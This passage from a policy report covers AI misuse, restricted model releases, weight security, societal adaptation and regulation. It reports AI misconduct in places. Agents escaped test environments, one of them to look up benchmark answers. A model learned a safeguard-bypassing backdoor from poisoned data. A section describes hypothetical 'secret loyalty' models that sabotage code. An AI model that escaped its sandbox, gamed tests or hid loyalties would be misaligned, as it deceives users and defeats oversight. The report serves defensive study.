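Most of these benefits come from good models that people can run and change, and don't depend on getting the best model as soon as it is ready. A hospital that summarises patient records loses little by waiting six months, though a defender who needs to find flaws before attackers do may lose a lot. Özcan and colleagues propose deciding case by case, with stricter conditions for more capable models and, in the most dangerous fields, weights available only to verified users. This seems reasonable, but verified users can leak weights,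 and one company's restrictions achieve little if another publishes an equally capable model the next month.

### Giving defenders the model first

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the weights of Claude Mythos Preview and at first let only trusted defenders use the model. This was the most cautious option short of not releasing it at all.

The main attraction of this approach is that a few recipients can protect a great many people. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox are the clearest result, and they benefit everyone who uses the browser. It is much less clear how many of the recipients' 10,000 or more discoveries led to repairs in time.

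Repairs may lag behind because AI can produce reports faster than volunteers can deal with them, a difficulty that arises at any fixed rate of repair. At a hypothetical rate of 100 a week, maintainers would take almost two years to repair 10,000 of these flaws. They would have repaired only 1,700 when GLM-5.3 arrived, about four months after Mythos Preview. To finish before it arrived, they would have needed to repair almost 600 a week. Anthropic and its partners would give a better account of the scheme's success by publishing how many repairs had reached users each month.

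Restricted access can fail in other ways. A recipient may lose control of an account, which would show up as unusual activity or as attacks on flaws that only the recipients knew about. The developer may also give access to too few organizations. Large software companies are obvious candidates, but a local authority that wrote its own benefits system needs help too, and no one else will search that system for flaws. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, security researchers think that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws may still have an advantage over attackers with open-weight ones.

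### Whether refusals hurt the wrong side

Zhuo and colleagues think developers rely far too much on preventing misuse. With AI agents, attackers no longer have to choose between quality and quantity, even if the agents aren't especially skilled. If an attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who tries 10,000 small firms spends $10,000 and breaks into about ten of them. The attacker profits if the average break-in brings in more than $1,000.

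A model's refusal to help with hacking can stop a law-abiding defender who wants to attack a copy of the company's own network to find out which flaws matter, but not an attacker whose model has had its refusals removed. Zhuo and colleagues therefore want developers to train AI agents to hack, so that defenders can foresee attacks instead of waiting for them.

They do not measure how much refusals hinder defenders. The terrorism benchmark described earlier gives some idea, since even requests framed as research mostly failed to get usable help. OpenAI evidently thought refusals were hindering security work, because in August 2026 it introduced a special version of its model for that work. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reports that Google has fixed a flaw found with the special version's help. According to The Next Web, OpenAI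 also counted more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system. Yet even with fewer refusals, the special version was worse than the standard model at finding flaws and writing reports, which OpenAI attributed to its shorter write-ups.

Refusals also hinder attackers more than Zhuo and colleagues suggest, as the operator in Taiwan found. They are a weak barrier to skilled attackers, but many attackers are unskilled. Defenders, unlike attackers, also have the alternative of proving who they are.

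Zhuo and colleagues' plan relies heavily on controlled access. Developers would test each hacking agent and assign it to a release tier based on its ability. The agents would work only on replicas of real systems, cut off from the internet, and developers would record everything they did. Developers would then use what the agents learned to train separate, purely defensive agents that they could safely release to everyone. The plan is closer to Anthropic's restricted release than to giving the public a hacking tool.

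Both parts of the plan have a weakness. The first is that an agent may escape from the replica during testing. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face from a security test the month before. Developers need to monitor the network from outside the replica, since an escape may not appear in the agent's own record. The second weakness is that a defensive agent's work can also help attackers. An agent that explains the cause of a flaw and suggests a repair has given an attacker most of what Epoch AI's model needed to attack Firefox.

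Biology raises the same issue, but the case for caution is stronger because repairs take much longer. *BioTIER* (2026) points out that broad filters may block legitimate scientific questions, and that most policies treat access as either public or private, with little guidance on verified researchers. It recommends grading questions by risk, so that a student can ask how a vaccine works, while questions closer to weapon-making require proof of identity or are refused.

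### Watching how people use a model

A developer that runs its own service can see what its customers ask, but rare abuse is hard to find among harmless conversations. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is part of an attack, and that a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In ten million conversations, the filter catches 95 of the 100 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms. More than 99% of the alarms are mistakes, so a company that closed an account at every alarm would mostly close the accounts of customers who had done nothing wrong.

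Misuse can also be spread across conversations that each look harmless. Zhuo and colleagues note that an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. Reviewers are more likely to spot misuse if they look at an account's behaviour over several weeks. A customer who scans one company's network may work there, but one who scans the networks of hundreds of companies in 11 countries almost certainly does not work for all of them.

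Closing an account stops an attack only if the attacker cannot easily open or steal another. Some operators also split their work among several developers' models, as Google's exploit_agent did, so that no company sees all of it. Developers can respond by verifying customers who want the most dangerous abilities and by warning one another about customers they ban. A developer's monitoring has failed when an outsider discovers the abuse first, as ThreatDown did with the criminal service running on Grok. Developers can measure how quickly they catch abuse by counting the days between an attacker's first harmful request and the ban, and by hiring testers to see how long they last before being banned.

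If monitoring cannot contain the harm, the developer can withdraw the model, though a narrower restriction is usually enough. For example, the developer might switch off the model's ability to run programs or restrict hacking questions to verified defenders. Withdrawal also cuts off every honest customer, some of whom may have built essential services on the model, so developers will be tempted to wait too long. They can resist that temptation more easily if they decide in advance what evidence would trigger withdrawal.

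### Protecting the weights from theft

These controls work only if nobody but the developer has the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into the hardware. They also set out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable governments. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) says developers have not yet fully put such protections in place.

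A large model's size makes it easier to protect from theft, because developers can limit how fast data leaves their network. At one megabyte per second, copying out a 500-gigabyte model takes almost six days, which leaves plenty of time to detect the theft. The limit does not stop someone from carrying the model out on a disk, so developers also have to keep the number of people and machines with access small. This is inconvenient for researchers who want to experiment with the model every day.

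Stolen weights are most valuable to a criminal when they are new. Open-weight models currently catch up after a few months, and from then on a criminal gains little by stealing weights instead of downloading free ones. Developers should therefore protect a model most strongly before and just after its release, when they are also busiest and most tempted to cut corners. Governments may want the weights for more than the model's abilities, since even an older model's weights could help them build their own models.

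A developer may never learn that its model's weights were stolen, because a careful thief has no reason to publish them. Unexplained outgoing traffic is one sign of theft. Another is an unknown service that gives the same unusual answers as the developer's model, though it might only be reselling access. Finding no signs is weak evidence that the weights are safe, so developers need to pay outsiders to try to steal them and see how far they get.

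### Insiders and hidden allegiances

An insider may not need to steal a model if they can change whom it serves. Banerjee and Aarne use the term "secret loyalty" for a model that advances one party's interests in all kinds of situations while appearing to serve its users. A backdoor is simpler. The model behaves normally until it receives a particular trigger, such as a phrase, and then does something harmful. Both are unusually treacherous forms of malicious AI because the victims are the system's own customers, who have good reason to trust it.

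Backdoors already exist. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code collections, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned a backdoor from it that let users get past its safeguards. Anthropic's researchers found that as few as 250 malicious documents can put a backdoor into models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and that the larger models did not need more. Banerjee and Aarne think that today's models lack the awareness and independence needed for a sophisticated secret loyalty, but that models might acquire them in the near future.

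In one imagined attack, set in 2028, foreign agents steal the passwords of engineers at an AI company and corrupt the training data of a popular programming model. The model then leaves subtle flaws in software, but only when it recognises American code. Nobody notices for nine months, and afterwards nobody can tell which of the programs written in that time are safe. A dishonest employee could do the same more easily because they wouldn't need to steal a password.

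Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of protection. The developer would control its computers strictly, so that no one person could change a model unobserved, and keep records that even administrators could not alter. Auditors would check where the training data came from and what it contains. They would also examine the finished model by testing its behaviour and looking for suspicious patterns in its weights. Even if the model passed these checks, the developer would treat it as possibly disloyal and monitor it in use. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four seriously underdeveloped.

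Controlling who can change the model looks the most promising, because later checks have to find something its maker has hidden. If 250 harmful documents are scattered among a billion, an auditor who reads a million at random has a 22% chance of seeing any of them. Behavioural tests are no easier, since testers would have to find the trigger by luck. Inspecting a model's internals avoids this problem in principle, but OpenAI's researchers found their "toxic persona" in a model they had themselves made misbehave. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would not know what to look for or whether it was there.

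Monitoring a model at work can help even if developers did not find its hidden loyalty beforehand. But the monitor is usually another AI model, and if it comes from the same training data or the same team, it may share the loyalty. A monitor from a different company would be safer. Outsiders are also needed because the insider responsible might be the head of the company and could order staff to switch off the other protections. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government teams test the companies' security and that private specialists try to poison the companies' models. If auditors then found only three of ten planted backdoors, people would know that an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no backdoors.

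Overall error rates are unlikely to reveal a hidden allegiance. Suppose a programming model normally leaves a serious flaw in 1% of its work, but in 5% of its work for defence contractors, who send 2% of its requests. The overall rate rises only to 1.08%, which looks like chance. Auditors would notice the fivefold difference only if they knew who the customers were and had some reason to compare their flaw rates.

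## How societies can prepare and respond

Some attackers will have models that no responsible developer controls. When one of their attacks gets through, the people who run hospitals, power grids, banks and health agencies have to deal with it, and the damage depends largely on how well they have prepared.

### Following a harm from cause to recovery

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to a disaster into five steps. Someone develops an AI capability, it spreads to more users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Developers and regulators have mostly tried to intervene in the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues want more work on adaptation, which means intervening in the later steps to reduce the harm from whatever AI is already available.

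Controls on development get harder to enforce as more people learn to build capable models. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. Controls also prevent good uses. Keeping virology out of a model to hinder bioterrorists also stops medical students from using it to learn the subject. Climate policy has a similar division between prevention, such as cutting emissions, and adaptation, such as building flood defences. Adaptation gets about 27% of the money.

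Bernardi and colleagues divide protective measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write personalised messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal its designs. As avoidance, the company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping staff contact details private, and the police can deter it by prosecuting offenders. As defence, training and warning software make it less likely that a message works. As remedy, false documents among the real ones reduce the value of stolen files to a buyer. In practice remedies come in two parts, because different people are often responsible for limiting the damage during an attack and repairing it afterwards.

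| Stage | Attack on software | Engineered disease | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Prosecute attackers and close their accounts | Screen orders for DNA | Police, AI developers, DNA suppliers |
| Block | Repair flaws and use safer designs | Clean indoor air and wear protective masks | Software makers, owners of networks and buildings |
| Limit | Disconnect infected machines and switch to backups | Detect the disease early, isolate cases and vaccinate | Network operators, health agencies |
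| Repair | Restore data and compensate victims | Treat patients and reopen services | Operators, insurers, governments |

The expected loss from attacks is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage each success does, times the share of that damage that nobody repairs. Halving all four factors cuts the loss to a sixteenth, and doing so is usually easier than making any one measure nearly perfect. The reduction is smaller if one failure defeats several measures. For example, a hospital that keeps its backups on the same network as its records can lose both in one attack.

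Bernardi and colleagues' framework is better for thinking of measures than for choosing between them, because they do not claim that their examples are worth the cost. They recommend a cycle of forecasting risks, picking responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. In an early case, the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge paid for defensive tools before attackers had comparable ones. But societies can be slow to act even on risks they understand, as the decades of delay over smoking showed, and the adaptation buffer for hacking is currently a matter of months.

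### Favouring technologies that help defence

Societies can also influence which technologies exist when an attack comes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technology in general but focus on kinds that help defence more than attack. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants it to be decentralized because he fears disempowerment as well as disaster. For example, air filters in every school would protect people without requiring an authority to inspect their computers.

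In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration*, Buterin compares island powers with peoples of the open steppe. Islands are easy to defend, so their inhabitants are more likely to value freedom, democracy and trade, while people on the steppe either conquer or are conquered. The comparison illustrates the hope behind defensive acceleration, but it is weak evidence, since Britain was protected by the sea and still conquered a large empire.

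It is hard to sort technologies into those that help defenders and those that help attackers. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it, so its effect depends on who gets it first and how quickly the flaws are fixed. A useful test is whether a technology would still protect people if attackers had it too. Air filters, vaccines, offline backups and software with fewer flaws all would, so they are the strongest candidates for extra money.

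The market will not supply enough defensive technology by itself. If a cinema cleans its air, some of the benefit goes to people who never visit it but would have caught a disease from someone who did, and the cinema cannot charge them. *reply to vitalik on d acc*, a reader's response on the forum LessWrong, makes a related objection, that later generations may abandon Buterin's philosophy if their incentives make it hard to follow. Even if not everyone shares that philosophy, governments can address part of this by buying defensive technology, and insurers can do so by charging less to organisations that use it.

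### Repairing software and protecting hospitals

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the companies named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. But they also wrote that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had accumulated for years, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

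Some of these companies sell both the models and the protection, which is a reason to treat their warnings with caution. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which sells neither, has given a similar warning. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

AI has sped up finding software flaws much more than installing fixes, which hospitals have to test first and then schedule around patient care. Twenty hospitals with the same records system could share one team, which would test each update once instead of 20 times. Such teams need permanent salaries, and an open letter does not specify a source of funding for them.

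Some medical and industrial machines can never receive an update. Their owners can put them on a separate network, let them contact only the few computers they need, and replace them on a fixed schedule. The flaws remain, but an intruder has to get through another barrier to reach them.

Better designs can prevent flaws. Many serious flaws come from programs that read or write the wrong part of a computer's memory, and newer programming languages rule out most such errors. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the flaws in its Android phone software to 24% in five years, after its programmers began writing new code in these languages. They left most of the old code alone, which is encouraging because few organisations can afford to rewrite everything. However, software makers have to do this work, and a water company can only demand it when buying software.

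### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Encryption is harder to repair than an ordinary program, because people have to replace a weak method everywhere they use it. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's researchers, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods, they have always existed. The companies see no immediate threat to the public.

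They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Britain learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The public heard on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. That day, eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

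The companies are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, the methods they used, and the exact dates of discovery. They have also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Anthropic had been much more open in July about two other attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that one weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither affected a system in use, so publishing them was safe.

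| Who has to switch | Earlier date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Several years away | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| US federal agencies | 2035 | 2030 |
| Google | Not stated | 2029 |
| Suppliers of new US national security systems | Not stated | 1 January 2027 |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have said they changed their plans in connection with these findings. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order had moved the federal deadline earlier in the year.

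Secrecy was probably right here. Naming an algorithm would show attackers where to look, and nobody can replace it within days. But two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too, and it might not tell anyone. Secrecy also keeps defenders from knowing which of their systems to replace first. Other governments and most private operators have to trust a warning they cannot check, from an agency that also breaks foreign codes.

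Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published unrelated research that weakened the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards, though not enough to break them. Otto's report linked the warning to that research, so a cautious reader could have concluded that the government was telling people to adopt methods that were at risk. British officials corrected this the next day, and the joint statement did so on 5 December. The US agencies could have avoided some of the confusion, without helping attackers, by saying at the outset that the warning was not about Anthropic's research.

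The switch also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted communications now. They can store them until they have a way to read them. The length of time for which the last messages sent under the old method lie open is

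exposure = time to switch + time the data must stay secret − time until attackers can read it

Suppose a hospital needs three years to switch to post-quantum encryption, its records must stay private for ten years, and attackers will be able to break its current encryption in eight. Records encrypted just before the switch would be exposed for five years. Finishing the switch a year sooner would cut that to four. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the NSA expects delay to raise costs and disrupt important systems.

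Nobody can promise that the replacement encryption methods will last. The NSA's advisory therefore stressed that being able to replace a method matters as much as its strength, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) gives similar advice. An organisation needs a list of where it uses encryption, and it needs equipment that lets it change the method without buying new machines. Otto quotes a security executive who expects critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money and staff to find this hardest. The executive has a commercial interest, because his company sells help with such changes, but his expectation fits the difficulty hospitals had with ordinary updates.

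### The price of haste

Repairing systems in a hurry can break them. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing airlines to cancel flights and hospitals to cancel appointments. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a run of outages in November 2026 that renewed this concern. Microsoft's email failed on 11 November, and two days later a network fault stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA had failures in the following week.

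In October, security agencies urged organisations to fix flaws that AI had recently helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed an outage at the NSA on these repairs, saying that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. The NSA said only that its network had failed during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts may both be true, although "routine" does not suggest rushed work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks also linked outages to the repairs.

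The other outages are weaker evidence. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI was not the cause. Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them. The evidence from November is therefore one outage that an official blamed on urgent repairs, some reports of similar cases, and several ordinary failures that happened to come close together.

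More tech outages are still likely. Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton told Americans to expect them. In *‘What the hell is going on?’* (2026), Geller expects businesses to struggle with ageing systems as AI keeps finding flaws. In DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026), former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can itself cause downtime.

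How long an organisation should test a security update before installing it depends on how soon an attack is likely. Suppose an update has a 2% chance of causing an outage if installed at once and 0.5% after three days of testing, and that a break-in would do ten times as much damage as an outage. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of a break-in is below one in 2,000 a day. The chance is well above that for a public website with a flaw that attackers already know about, but may be far below it for a machine on a closed network.

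Organisations can avoid much of this dilemma by updating a few machines first, watching them for some hours, and keeping a quick way to restore the old version. A single deadline for everything pushes people to skip these steps. The head of the NCSC recommended a "measured approach" to the new cryptography for most users, while pressing those with sensitive data to hurry.

### Preparing for an engineered disease

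An attacker who wants to make a virus may have to buy pieces of its DNA. Suppliers can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium says its members, who do both, account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. Attackers have good reason to prefer a supplier that does not check, so the other 20% could serve far more than 20% of them. In 2025, most countries still let suppliers choose whether to screen.

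In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of toxins could get past some of the screening software. They told the suppliers and governments before publishing and withheld the most sensitive details. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The procedure was much like the one in the cryptography case, but here suppliers could install the repair within months.

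If screening fails, the size of the outbreak when the response begins depends on how early it is detected. When infections double every three days, a system that raises the alarm at 100 cases instead of 1,000 gains about ten days. Testing sewage is a promising way to detect outbreaks early, because infected people shed virus into it before they see a doctor. In 2024 the US sewage monitoring programme covered roughly two fifths of the population. But it tested mainly for known viruses, so it could miss a new one, and many poorer countries had nothing comparable. To detect new viruses, health agencies would have to sequence whatever genetic material they find in sewage, which costs more and produces many false leads.

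Protective equipment works against almost any airborne disease, even one that nobody has identified. Its effect depends heavily on how many people use it. Suppose each patient would infect three others without masks, and a mask halves the amount of pathogen its wearer breathes out and breathes in. If everyone wears one, each patient infects 0.75 others and the outbreak shrinks. If only 60% do, each patient infects 3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 1.5 others, and the outbreak keeps growing, though more slowly.

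Most countries cannot buy enough masks once a pandemic has started. In March 2020, US officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks the country might need in a year. Reusable respirators would help, since a nurse can wear the same one for months. Cleaner air in hospitals and schools would also help, because it protects people who forget or refuse to wear a mask. Employers and building owners would have to put both in place before a pandemic starts.

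Vaccines take longer. In 2020 it took almost 11 months from the publication of the coronavirus's genome to the first approval of a fully tested vaccine, in Britain. That was a record, but at the end of 2021 only about 58% of the world's people, and fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries, had received a dose. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund, wants to have a vaccine ready for approval and large-scale production within 100 days, not counting delivery. If infections doubled every three days, they would double more than 30 times in 100 days, so without masks, clean air and isolation the vaccine would come too late for most people.

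### Stopping a harmful system that is already running

A defender who finds a malicious agent usually cannot reach the machine it runs on, but can control what the agent reads. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a message on a web page could make such an agent stop. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful instructions for web-browsing agents, for example to collect people's personal details. The researchers put a stopping signal on the second page each agent visited and recorded what the agent did next.

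One signal was a plain legal notice that cited laws against computer misuse. Excluding runs that the model refused before seeing the notice, the notice stopped GPT-5.2 in 73% of runs, Grok-4.3 in 28%, and a stripped version of Alibaba's Qwen in 0.16%. It evidently works on models trained to respect the law. It can therefore help against someone who misuses a well-behaved model, but it does almost nothing to stop the stripped models that defenders have most reason to fear.

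Two other signals, which relied less on respect for the law, did better, each stopping the stripped model in more than a third of runs. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing a model's refusals changes how it responds to its user but not to text it finds elsewhere. An attacker can weaken this effect by telling the agent to expect such signals. With Grok-4.3, this warning cut the success rate of the study's best-performing type of signal from 71% to 31%.

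These figures are closer to a best case than a forecast, because the test ensured that every agent saw the signal, whereas a real agent might never open the page. The signals also stopped honest agents. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of a set of harmless tasks without any signal, but only 1.6% with the legal notice and 22% with the least disruptive of the effective signals. A shop that put such a notice on every page would block its customers' shopping assistants. Lee and colleagues suggest using signals only where harm is concentrated, such as on payment pages. In the longer term, they propose a shared protocol for websites to specify what agents may do, but a stripped agent would probably not follow that either.

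### Cutting off a system and recovering

Defenders therefore have to take away what the system needs. An agent that rents its computing stops when the cloud provider closes the account, and one that depends on a commercial model stops when the developer cuts off access. If the system is making money, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze the proceeds. No single party sees the whole attack. The victim notices an intrusion, the developer sees odd requests, and the cloud provider sees a customer using a lot of computing power. They need to agree beforehand whom to call at night and how much evidence justifies a shutdown. Even a well-equipped company can respond too slowly. Insurance Journal reports that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

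Systems that run on private or stolen machines are much harder to stop. If a system has ten copies and defenders have a 90% chance of finding each one, they will find all ten only about 35% of the time, and a single remaining copy may be able to start again. Switching off hijacked computers also harms their owners, which may include hospitals.

In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal program that had infected computers around the world, and later used those servers to remove it from victims' computers. This worked because the infected machines received commands from servers that police could find. Agents that run a local model can keep operating without such commands. National police and network operators would then have to find and clear infected machines one by one, including in countries that may not cooperate. There is no established plan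 for doing this at the speed of an autonomous attack.

Finding out who is responsible can wait until the attack has stopped. Closing an account requires only good evidence that the account is doing harm, whoever owns it. An arrest requires evidence about a person, and a government needs to be even more certain before it retaliates against another state. Clues inside the software, such as the Russian comment in the settings of exploit_agent, are often poor evidence of who is responsible. Payments, rented servers and the operator's mistakes are usually better evidence. Investigators should copy the affected machines before anyone wipes them, though this can be hard to insist on when a hospital wants its records back.

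Restoring services too early can let the attacker back in. The operator has to fix the original weakness and change stolen passwords first, then restore data from a backup made before the break-in. A hospital that keeps only two weeks of backups may have no safe copy if an intruder was inside for 30 days, so it also needs older backups stored offline. Essential services come back first, and staff have to work by hand in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues recommend drills for restarting power grids and repairing damaged systems, and schemes that spread the cost beyond the victims. Small hospitals and water companies are the least likely to have practised. They can start by switching off one system on a quiet afternoon to find out which jobs staff no longer know how to do without it.

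## Choosing laws and international measures

Governments can pay for such drills. Unlike hospitals and software companies, they can also imprison people, ban sales, inspect companies and threaten other states. But someone who builds malicious AI is already prepared to break the law, so a rule often does more good if it binds somebody the builder depends on, such as the developer of the original model or the company that rents out the hardware.

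| Whom the rule binds | What it can require | Effect on a builder who ignores the law |
|---|---|---|
| Users | No hacking, fraud or terrorism | Punishment afterwards, if police can find and arrest them |
| Developers | Tests before release, payment for damage | None directly, but may leave them without a good model to convert |
| Hosting sites | Removal of stripped models | A longer search for a copy |
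| Computing providers | Checks on customers' identity | Exposure if they rent hardware, none if they own it |
| Chip makers and dealers | Sales licences, tracking | Stops large-scale training but not the use of a downloaded model |
| Holders of secret weights | Strong security | Prevents theft but does nothing about published weights |

### Punishing users

Criminal law is the only instrument in the table that deals with attackers directly. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). The order relies on existing crimes, so prosecutors only have to prove the break-in and do not need a legal definition of malicious AI, which Yampolskiy had foreseen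 would be awkward to write.

The authorities also have to catch the attacker. Suppose someone expects to earn $50,000 from a series of break-ins and dreads prison as much as losing $1 million. The threat of prison deters them only if they think the chance of conviction is above 5%. That chance may well be lower for someone who attacks organisations in a dozen foreign countries. AI also lets one person attack more targets in the same time, and the risk of arrest may not rise as fast as the income. Prison does not deter people who are willing to die in an attack, although police can sometimes arrest them while they are preparing.

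Suppliers are easier to find because anyone selling a criminal chatbot has to advertise and collect payments, which gives investigators leads. But people don't need a seller to download a free model whose safeguards have been removed.

### The American reviews of new models

The June order's other main instrument is a review of new models before release. PBS reports in *Trump signs executive order* that Trump had cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the final text rules this out because it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

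The National Security Agency runs classified tests of a model's hacking ability to determine whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). If it does, its developer can give the government and selected partners access for up to 30 days before public release. Officials finished the framework in early August and discussed it with more than a dozen companies, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House did not publish it.

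The reviews may not be fully voluntary. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) describes two interventions in June, before the framework existed. The Commerce Department used an export-control order to make Anthropic take two of its best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Then the government had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, whom officials approved one at a time. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told the newspaper that a company could hardly refuse to cooperate once the White House considered its model a security risk. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

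Officials can act quickly this way, which matters when defenders have only a few months. But neither the companies nor the public knows what makes a model too dangerous, so they can't tell whether officials are applying the same standard to everyone. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for the criteria.

The reviews do not apply to open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The exemption leaves out the models that a malicious builder can most easily convert and that nobody can recall. It is partly reasonable, because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which could decline to take part in a voluntary American scheme. Reviewing closed models can also warn the government what open-weight models will be able to do some months later.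 Hospitals and water companies could use that warning too, but they do not see the classified results.

Less prominent parts of the order may do more against attackers who have their own models. Federal agencies are to set up a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity and give state and local authorities better access to defensive AI tools. These measures help no matter which model an attacker uses, even if its developer did not cooperate.

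### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

Congress has been slower. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three more ambitious proposals had been put forward by 4 December, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

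Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the original version in July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Obernolte, the original bill's leading Republican, has not formally joined the revised one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Both bills leave testing to independent organisations.

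The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and regulators could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. If that continues, they will match today's best closed models about a year before most of the act takes effect, even if Congress passes it now.

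A testing requirement also depends on capable testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a legal barrier to release would be effective only if the government's testing centre, CAISI, had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could test models itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. The workload looks manageable, since CAISI would have two or three reviews under way at a time if each company released six models a year and each review took 30 days. It would have far more to do if it also tested every capable open-weight model and the altered copies that people make.

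A law's definition of whom it covers can exclude the people it most needs to reach. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with a draft of the Great American AI Act, the broader framework that the original FRONTIER Act came from. The draft covers only frontier developers with revenue above $50 million. This spares small firms paperwork, but a criminal group or a new company backed by a hostile state might report no revenue.

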